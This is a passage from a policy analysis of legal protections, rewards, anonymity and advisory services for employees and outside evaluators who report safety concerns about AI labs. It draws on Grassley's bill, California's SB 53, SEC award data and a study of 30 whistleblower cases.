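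It is less clear whether these laws cover an evaluator whose work is unrelated to the government's contract. They refer to an employee of a contractor without requiring that person to work on the contract, and the words about danger do not mention the contract either. A lab would probably argue that Congress meant to protect government spending, not to regulate everything a contractor does. No publicly known court decision has applied either law to a warning about an AI model. Before relying on these laws, an employee should find out whether the lab has a current contract and with which agency.

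In May 2026 the Senate passed the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, which would widen these protections. Among other changes, it would replace the defence law's reference to employees with the broader term "protected individual". The stated purpose of its predecessor, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, was to protect contractors and other whistleblowers when a federal employee orders the retaliation. This protection could matter if an agency wanted a model quickly and told the lab to remove an evaluator who was delaying it. The House scheduled the 2026 bill for its floor on 30 November, but the bill is not publicly known to have become law.

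### How much the bill would burden companies

Bullock and Arnold argue that Grassley's bill would burden companies very little. Companies can comply by not retaliating, and the bill doesn't make them test models, delay releases or fill in forms. As of mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold had seen no substantial opposition from industry. They also noted that Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had reacted favourably to SB 53, which then had a broader whistleblower section than the final law.

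This is mostly right, but retaliation cases cost money even when the employer wins. A manager who wants to dismiss an evaluator for poor work would need good records, because the lab might later have to meet the clear and convincing standard. Some employees may also report a weak concern when they expect to lose their jobs. The bill partly guards against this by requiring the belief to be reasonable. The borrowed aviation procedures also require the Labor Department to dismiss without investigation any complaint that lacks basic evidence that the report contributed to the punishment. An employee who complains in bad faith may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, which is too little to deter many people.

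The bill wouldn't protect a disgruntled employee who took trade secrets to a competitor, which is the main worry about trade secrets, because it covers only reports inside the company or to officials. It may do too little for honest employees. It protects "lawful" acts, and the existing immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only suspected violations of law. If an evaluator gave an agency confidential test results about a danger that broke no law, the lab could argue that the disclosure was unlawful. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to reports of danger.

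Business groups opposed SB 53's whistleblower section partly because California already had a general law, and they could make the same objection to the federal bill. The bill does overlap with existing law on false statements, since staff at a listed lab in California can often already rely on Sarbanes-Oxley and section 1102.5. But no federal law protects private-sector AI workers in general when they report a danger that breaks no law, and in states without a good whistleblower law, the bill would not duplicate state protections. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Grassley's office, advocacy groups stress the value of past disclosures about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

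### The evaluator under Grassley's bill

If Grassley's bill became law, the evaluator in the test case could safely tell the manager that the lab's public report was false, provided the evaluator reasonably believed that the claim broke the FTC Act or another federal law. The evaluator could then tell the FTC without also writing to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The protection would apply whether or not the lab was publicly traded. It would also cover an evaluator who was an independent contractor, which neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 clearly does.

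A complaint about the missing team alone, such as "We have no one to run the tests we promised," would be riskier because it describes only a broken promise. A worker could describe a danger and the failure to respond to it by writing, "The last model gave useful answers about making a pathogen, this one is stronger, and we have no one to test it."

The conversation with the journalist would remain unprotected, so the lab could still try to blame the dismissal on the leak.

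If the lab has said nothing false and the evaluator knows only that a new model could help someone kill a great many people, the bill would probably protect a report to the government. To avoid a dispute over the words "appropriately respond", the evaluator should tell the manager in writing, ask what the lab intends to do and keep a record of the answer. If the lab plans to release the model within days, that plan is evidence of an inadequate response, and the evaluator need not wait to report.

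An evaluator at an outside testing organisation would have only half of this protection. The bill applies to anyone engaged in commerce who pays a worker, which should include a nonprofit testing organisation, and the violation reported need not be the employer's own. The organisation therefore could not lawfully dismiss the evaluator for telling the government about the lab. Gitau and colleagues warn that the bill leaves such evaluators out because they work for the testing organisation and not for the lab, but this slightly overstates the gap.

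But the lab doesn't pay the evaluator, so the bill would not stop the lab from retaliating. The lab could bar the evaluator from its systems or end its partnership with the evaluator's organisation. Reporting to the lab first would also be risky, because the bill protects internal reports only when they are made to people at the worker's own employer. An evaluator who found that a lab had misreported their results would do better to tell their own supervisor and a government agency.

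Congress has fixed a similar gap before. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company. Grassley, who had helped write that law, objected, and in 2010 Congress extended it to subsidiaries. The Initiative proposes that the AI bill protect anyone a lab has given access to a non-public model under a written agreement, and forbid retaliation by any company that can influence that person's work. The lab could still end a partnership for ordinary reasons, but not because a tester had told the government what the tests found.

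## Rewards, anonymity and advice in past whistleblower cases

A ban on retaliation helps a worker only after the employer has retaliated, and that help can take years. Trevor Murray won a jury verdict against UBS over his dismissal, but nearly fourteen years after he was dismissed, an appeals court had thrown out the verdict twice. Someone deciding whether to report a lab will also want to know what they could lose by reporting it and whether anybody would act on the report.

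*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers chosen at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Each case typically took between an hour and a half and three hours to research, using interviews, news reports and academic papers. Beri and Baker filled in 58 fields per case, including the employer, the wrongdoing, and the whistleblower's actions and motives. The paper gives a range where the sources left a question open.

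Moral reasons played a part in at least 26 of the 30 cases. A grudge played a part in at least ten and money in eight, often alongside a moral motive. At least 27 of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives.

Between 17 and 20 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Six to nine lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 13 to 17 and helped the careers of at least five.

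Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, and half went straight to an outsider. At least 25 had told an outsider by the time of their last report. A law like Dodd-Frank, which protects only people who have already written to the SEC, would therefore have left many of them unprotected when they first spoke up.

### The people who stayed silent

Everyone in the sample reported something, so the study can't show what stops other people from reporting. At least 13 of the whistleblowers feared retaliation and 12 doubted that anyone would act, but they reported anyway. Colleagues who kept quiet may have been more afraid, or just as afraid but with less proof or smaller savings. Beri and Baker collected information on some of these colleagues, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

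The sample also leaves out people whose managers listened and fixed the problem, because such people seldom become famous. It therefore probably overstates how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation and end up reporting outside their organization. Only four people in the sample sought anonymity, which almost certainly understates how common anonymous reporting is, as Beri and Baker acknowledge.

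The finding on motives also needs some caution, because whistleblowers have good reason to describe themselves as principled. Beri and Baker checked their accounts against other people's, but Beri built the dataset and the paper describes no check by a second coder. Still, a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, all of whom stood to earn a reward, also found that their leading motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

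Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive and investigate reports about AI companies:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of any sanction.
2. Set sanctions high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Prohibit retaliation, and ideally look for it without waiting for complaints.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
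5. Accept anonymous reports, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Secure the office's computers so that nobody can steal whistleblowers' identities.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process reports well.
8. Publicise the programme through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust by showing that the office is effective, for example through public endorsements.
10. Consider an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to report.

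The retaliation figures from the 30 cases support protection for whistleblowers fairly directly. The cases provide less support for rewards, because only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so that recommendation rests mostly on economic research and the SEC's record.

### What the SEC has paid

The usual model for rewards is the SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money collected in successful cases. By mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold.

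Most whistleblower tips to the SEC earn no award. The agency's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. The SEC granted awards to 48 people that year and denied them to 275.

Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that awards recovered somewhat in fiscal year 2026. The earlier totals in this table come from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*.

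| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Awards to individuals | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.25 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The headline of Wang's August 2026 article is wrong about the average award. According to the article, 27 people had received $88 million so far that year, or more than $3 million each, which is well above the 2025 average. But the typical award was small. Three people had received nearly 90% of the money, and 14 had received less than $500,000 each. The typical award is a better guide than the average for someone deciding whether to risk their career.

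The largest award that year, more than $50 million, went to someone who helped the SEC early in its investigation of a company that had misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). An employee of a publicly traded AI lab could in principle receive a similar award for exposing a false safety claim, but only if the claim misled investors and the SEC collected a very large amount.

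Some SEC rules could reduce an AI worker's award or rule it out. The agency cut eight awards in 2025 because the whistleblowers had waited unreasonably long to report. It also refuses to pay for information that arrives after an official request on the same subject. An employee who asks the FTC for a formal demand because of a non-disclosure agreement could therefore lose an SEC award unless they write to the SEC first. Even a successful claim may pay nothing when the award is made. In 2025, one whistleblower who had saved the SEC's staff a great deal of work won an award, but the agency had not collected any money from the case to share.

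### Do rewards bring better reports?

Some of the best evidence on rewards comes from the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets private individuals sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the proceeds. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, studied appeals-court decisions that increased the financial incentive to sue. Greater incentives led to more lawsuits and longer government investigations. They also increased the share of suits that the government joined and the share that ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

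In an earlier, less encouraging paper, the same researchers (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) found that only 30% of the lawsuits in their sample settled, which raised the concern that rewards attract many meritless claims. Only half of the whistleblowers had first reported the problem inside the company, so rewards may also lead people to bypass managers who would have fixed it.

Neither figure shows that rewards caused the problem. The government can decline a sound case because it is small or hard to prove. The 2019 paper also found that whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at badly governed companies, which were more likely to retaliate. The 2021 study is stronger evidence on the quality of reports because it measured what changed when the incentives grew.

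Economist Niklas Wallmeier's review of experiments, which Beri and Baker cite, similarly found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. It found conflicting evidence on whether money weakens people's moral reasons for reporting.

Rewards may also deter companies from breaking the law. Chicago Booth describes research by Heemin Lee of Baruch College, who examined companies subject to state false-claims laws or the SEC's programme and concluded that such programmes can help deter fraud. But the SEC's programme introduced stronger protection against retaliation along with its rewards, so its effect can't be credited to the money alone.

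Critics worry that rewards encourage false reports as well as true ones. Beri and Baker answer that false reports do little harm to compliance as long as they fail. If false reports often succeeded, companies would expect a fine whether or not they obeyed the law, and would have less reason to obey it. This is a good argument, but it depends on an office with enough staff to review reports and reject the bad ones, which takes time. The SEC barred five people from its programme in 2025 over frivolous award claims.

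### Many broken promises carry no fine

A programme that pays whistleblowers a share of fines works best where fines are common and large. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, including $343 million in civil penalties. Nobody is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53, and the law doesn't offer whistleblowers a share of penalties. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Where no law makes a safety framework binding, a company may face no fine for breaking it.

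The European Union can impose much larger fines. A lab with $5 billion in annual turnover could owe up to $150 million for failing to evaluate its most powerful model, and a 10% reward for the whistleblower would be $15 million. But the EU's Whistleblower Directive doesn't require rewards, and Grassley's bill in Congress would ban retaliation without offering them.

Another difficulty is that an award comes after a violation and a fine, whereas a warning about a dangerous model is most useful before its release. If the evaluator in the test case persuades the authorities to intervene and the lab delays the model, there may be no violation and therefore no fine to share.

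A reward can also give a whistleblower a reason to wait, since a longer violation may bring a larger fine and so a larger reward. The SEC discourages this by reducing rewards for late reporting. Beri and Baker suggest that a programme might treat auditors differently, because finding problems is already their job. The same argument could exclude an AI lab's own evaluators, who are often the only people who know that a test never took place.

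### An award against $2 million in shares

Suppose California did pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of SB 53 penalties. If the evaluator reported that the lab broke its framework, and the lab paid the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, the evaluator would receive $100,000 to $300,000. They would get nothing under the SEC's rules, which allow awards only when the sanctions in a case exceed $1 million.

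Suppose the evaluator has $2 million in unvested shares, roughly the value of the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI, and would lose them if dismissed. The larger award would replace 15% of that loss, and the smaller one 5%. The lab would have to pay the maximum penalty for seven violations before a 30% award exceeded $2 million. A 10% award would take twenty violations to reach that amount.

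Even if the $300,000 were certain, reporting would lose the evaluator money on average if the chance of dismissal were above 15%. Between 20 and 30% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample lost their jobs unjustly, though the sample is of famous cases and may overstate the risk. At 20%, the expected loss from dismissal is $400,000.

If the report had only a 25% chance of leading to the penalty, the expected award would fall to $75,000. The evaluator could then expect a net gain only if the chance of dismissal were below 4%.

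These sums leave out lost salary, which is large in this industry. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos estimate in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* that a whistleblower under the False Claims Act can expect to receive about $140,000, which helps to make up for lost income. Gitau and colleagues cite median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, so $140,000 is about three months' earnings for them. OpenAI's Sam Altman has claimed that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few people paid this much would report a lab for $300,000, although the money might help someone who already wanted to report.

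Raising the percentage wouldn't solve the problem, because even the entire penalty would replace only half of the evaluator's shares. Beri and Baker think AI whistleblowers may need more than 30%, but they accept that a reward must stay below the penalty. If a $1 million penalty earned a $1.5 million reward, a company and an employee could arrange a violation, pay the penalty and split the extra $500,000.

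California could set much larger penalties, or it could pay whistleblowers for their losses regardless of the fine. For now, a retaliation claim that recovers the value of the evaluator's shares would be worth far more to the evaluator than part of an SB 53 penalty. The lack of any statement in Grassley's bill on whether back pay includes equity is therefore a serious weakness.

### Anonymity in a small team

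Whistleblowers have much less to fear if their employer can't identify them. But of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity, two later lost it. One was Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor who leaked a classified report to the news outlet *The Intercept* in 2017. Investigators found that six people had printed the document, and only Winner had email contact with the outlet from a work computer.

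An AI lab could narrow its search in the same way. Suppose eight people can open the results of a dangerous-capability test, and an anonymous report quotes a number from those results. Access records show that five of the eight opened the file that month. If only one of those five had complained to a manager about the tests, the lab would have an obvious suspect. Even if SB 53's anonymous reporting channel hides the sender's name, the facts in the report can help identify the sender.

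A whistleblower can reduce the risk of being identified by leaving out details that only a few people know, but those details are often what make a report convincing. Almost anybody in the building could report that the lab has no biosecurity testers, but a report that the lab stopped the pathogen test on 3 March after eleven of forty questions probably came from someone in the room. The added detail gives an investigator somewhere to start, but it also gives the lab a way to start looking for the whistleblower.

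A lawyer can help by sending the report and relaying the investigator's questions. The evaluator could also tell officials which records to request without quoting them, so that the lab first sees the revealing details in a formal demand for documents. This works only if the agency has the power to demand the records and is willing to use it.

Beri and Baker point out that whistleblowers who give their names publicly can deter retaliation, because outsiders will notice if the employer punishes them. They also suspect that stress leads some people to overlook the option of staying anonymous. They cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

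### Lawyers, experts and legal funds

Several organisations now help AI workers before they report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) advises them to get legal help before raising a concern, even internally, because what they have signed and already said affects their protection. For instance, a lawyer might tell an evaluator at a private lab to write to the SEC before speaking to their manager, an option the evaluator no longer has if they seek advice only after being dismissed.

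The Initiative also runs Third Opinion, a service for people who aren't sure whether a technical problem is serious. The worker sends a question through an anonymous encrypted tool. The Initiative works with the worker to choose independent experts, asks them the question in confidence and passes back their answers. It hopes this will resolve many concerns. If the worker is still worried, the Initiative helps them find a lawyer.

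This could be useful to an evaluator who has seen only part of a lab's testing. An expert might be able to say whether another test covers the same danger. An answer that supports the evaluator's concern would also help show that their belief was reasonable. But the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers disclosures to officials and attorneys, and doesn't mention independent experts. The evaluator should ask a general question, such as "Can this type of test detect that ability?", and leave out the lab's results.

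AIWI acknowledges that most whistleblower support organisations have no AI specialists, so it offers to supply experts when a worker asks one of these organisations for help. A lawyer experienced in accounting fraud may know how to protect a client but be unable to judge whether a missing test matters.

Legal costs are a separate obstacle, and AIWI lists funds that offer AI whistleblowers free legal advice or grants towards those costs. One is the AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund, run by LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology), whose attorneys can also give free, confidential advice. Workers may apply to more than one fund, but each fund can refuse any case and decides how much to give. A grant for legal expenses doesn't cover rent or replace lost shares, so even a worker with a free lawyer may need savings to last through a long case.

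### An office that can judge a technical report

A whistleblower also needs somebody in government who can tell whether the report is right. Suppose the evaluator tells an agency that the lab tested only a version of the model trained to refuse dangerous requests. Nobody would then know what the model would do if someone stole it and removed that training. An official without technical knowledge might see a completed test and close the case.

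Beri and Baker want one office to handle such reports for the whole AI industry, and they warn against copying the SEC's staffing. They cite a criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to review tens of thousands of tips a year. At the 2025 volume, that is at least 540 tips per staff member, or about 300 excluding the 12,000 tips that two people sent. An AI office would presumably receive far fewer reports, but each could take much longer to check.

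The office's staff would need to understand how labs test models, and the labs pay people with that knowledge very well. The office could hire a small permanent team and bring in outside specialists for particular cases, provided it checked them for ties to the lab concerned. It would also need secure systems, because a report might contain the sender's name and a working method for making a pathogen.

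The proposed advice service could help employees more than a reward would. An evaluator who isn't sure whether a concern meets the legal test could ask before risking a report. The office's approval would be strong evidence that the evaluator's belief was reasonable, but if the office said no and the evaluator reported anyway, the lab might use that answer against them. Congress would have to make the advice confidential, and should probably keep the advisers separate from the investigators.

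The office could cover more than safety tests. Beri and Baker suggest using whistleblowers to detect smuggling of export-controlled AI chips. They would also offer people abroad who report violations S visas, which the United States gives to foreign witnesses who help with criminal investigations.

Whistleblowers could help governments check one another's compliance with a treaty on AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include whistleblower programmes among six ways to do this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They consider these programmes relatively simple and ready to use because no new technology is needed. But they are unsure how well the programmes would work, since that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

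The same uncertainty applies inside a single lab. Dozens of employees may notice that a lab has no testing team, and any of them could report it, but if two loyal executives change a test result after the evaluators submit it, perhaps nobody else will ever know.
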